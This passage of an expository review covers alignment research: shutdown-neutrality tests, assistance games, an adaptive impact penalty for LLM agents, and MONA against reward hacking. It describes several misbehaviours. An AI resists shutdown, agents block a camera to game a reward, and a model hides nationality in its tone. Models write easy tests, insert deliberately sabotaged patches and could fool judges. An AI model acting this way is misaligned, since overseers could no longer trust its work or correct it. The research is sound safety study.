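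This experiment includes training pressure and tests for the incentive that worried Soares and colleagues. But the models only choose between options in a written scenario, and they are far too weak to actually resist a shutdown. The result is also fragile. The April version of the paper reported near-perfect neutrality for a language model, but the researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results, and they reran the experiments with the order randomized.

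### A helper that has to guess the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call assistance games in 2016. A person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. Both try to maximize the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the situation at time t, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the assistant, γ gives later rewards less weight, and θ is the goal that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to infer θ from what the person does. In theory it gains nothing by fooling her, because its reward depends on her actual goal and not on her opinion of its work.

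Earlier experiments had used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. Each change to the blocks earns a point if it is correct and loses one if it is wrong. A standard training method failed because most early guesses lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. The paper's method, also called AssistanceZero, separately predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches for actions that are likely to help.

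The table gives results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with this assistant than when they built alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

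The original problem is about an assistant that lacks information about a person's goal, so hiding that information from the assistant tests the problem directly. In most debate experiments, hidden information is a substitute for some other gap. The new experiment also makes the original problem much harder than earlier tests did. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant under the intended reward and tried it with real people.

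But the training program had the blueprint and could score every block. Most human goals have no blueprint, and a designer may describe them wrongly. Soares and colleagues had warned in 2015 that uncertainty about a goal doesn't protect against this kind of mistake. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The AI studies which drugs are most satisfying and still resists being turned off. The building game can't produce this failure because its definition of success is correct by design.

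Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way, with a second language model that is given the user's task and judges whether the chatbot has completed it. This would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the judge-hacking experiments suggest that the chatbot might learn to fool the judge instead.

### From side effects to reviewers' scores

An impact measure discourages an AI from making large changes that nobody asked for. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner and colleagues measured impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. If a robot smashes a machine to reach a box sooner, it can no longer do any task that needs the machine. The penalty can therefore be large even if nobody told the robot that the machine mattered. The agent's reward becomes

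R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue the i-th other goal afterwards, and a₀ is a cautious action such as doing nothing. A larger λ makes the agent more conservative.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted this penalty for language-model agents. The agent's ability to pursue other goals is hard to calculate, so they replaced each Qᵢ with a score from an overseer, such as a smaller language model. The penalty then depends on how differently the overseers rate an action and the cautious alternative. This makes the method practical but changes what it measures. AUP penalizes a destructive action because it destroys options, whereas the new version penalizes it only slightly if the overseers don't detect anything unusual about it.

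Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. After each action, a controller receives the loss ℓ, which in their programming test is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. It then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. With a 5% target, it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase in λ from one harmful action.

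They prove that after t + 1 actions, the average loss is at most

α + [(L − λ₀)/η + 1] / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and L is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the cautious action. If L is 2, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the extra term is about 21 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.2 after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

The guarantee requires a harmless cautious action to be available every time. The overseers must give every other action a score at least slightly different from the cautious action's. The controller must also find out afterwards whether the chosen action did harm, though it can tolerate some noise and delay in this feedback. As with Christiano's low-stakes bound, the guarantee covers an average over many decisions, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It wouldn't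 protect the diamond in the vault, because the controller would become more careful only after losing it.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project.

| Choice of patch | Problems solved | Flawed patches accepted |
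|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Controller with a 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Controller with a 25% target | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Always the most thorough | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The controller came close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. With the 5% target, it solved seven more problems than the cautious option and let through 15 sabotaged patches, so a company might reasonably prefer the cautious option.

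The test uses weaker reviewers and deliberate sabotage, which preserves two of the original difficulties of supervision. But the experimenters told the controller after every choice whether the accepted patch was sabotaged. The test therefore depends more heavily on correct answers than most debate experiments, which use them only for scoring.

### Approving a plan before its results

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose actions because an overseer approves of them, not because the actions lead to some outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite this as a source with a similar aim and turn it into a training method. (Farquhar and Varma had also led the 2023 critique of CCS.) Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate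 of how useful it will be later:

immediate reward + approval

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later trick. In one test, which resembles ELK's vault, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. Agents that plan many steps ahead learn to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA pushes in only one box, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and no approval.

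In another test, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten version alone. In the training data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an applicant it should reject. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

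A third experiment had a model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but easy test cases that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests that neither model saw. Both training methods used the same flawed rewards, and MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to detect it. The experiment keeps more of the original problem than most debate and probe experiments do, because the experimenters didn't tell the model to cheat and MONA didn't depend on knowing the right answer.

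Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards. This is the kind of result about incentives that Soares and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model might have learned to cheat in some other way. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its actions.

The overseer has to judge the plan before seeing its result. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed model finish the task and used the result as the approval, and the model went back to signalling nationality. But an overseer who judges only the plan will reject good ideas that she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert players until after the game. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

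The experiments are also simpler than the situation they represent. The language-model tasks have only two steps, and people can easily understand the tricks once they see them. In the camera test, the approval came from a good solution the researchers had already worked out, although the method still worked in some versions when they added noise to the approval. In the loan test, the researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it, so the monitor probably didn't teach the model to be secretive.

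### The losses they share

| | Shutdown tests | Assistance game | Impact penalty | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between AI and supervisor | Small | Hidden goal, as in the original | Weaker reviewers with partial information | Small |
| Training pressure | None | Yes | None | Yes |
| Human supervisor | None | Real players in the final test | None | None |
| Concealment | None | None | On instruction | Learned in the loan test |
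| Worst-case standard | No | No | Bound on average harm | Theorem about incentives |
| Answers nobody can check | Obedience is visible, motives are not | Blueprint known | Answer given after every choice | Known, but the cure doesn't need them |

Experiments on debate and ELK lack the original problem's large capability gap and uncheckable answers, which is fairly typical of revived proposals. None of these experiments involves a system whose plans humans can't understand, and in every one the researchers could tell whether the AI had done what they wanted. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization have the same two limits.

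The other losses seem easier to avoid. MONA and the neutrality training are both based on a theory of what gives a system a reason to misbehave. Both change the reward to remove that reason, then check whether the behaviour changes. This makes them more plausible tests of the original idea than a shutdown test that only counts refusals.

MONA still needs someone to judge each step correctly, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with scalable oversight to help with this. If that oversight is debate, MONA also has debate's problem, which is that a capable model can learn to fool the judge.
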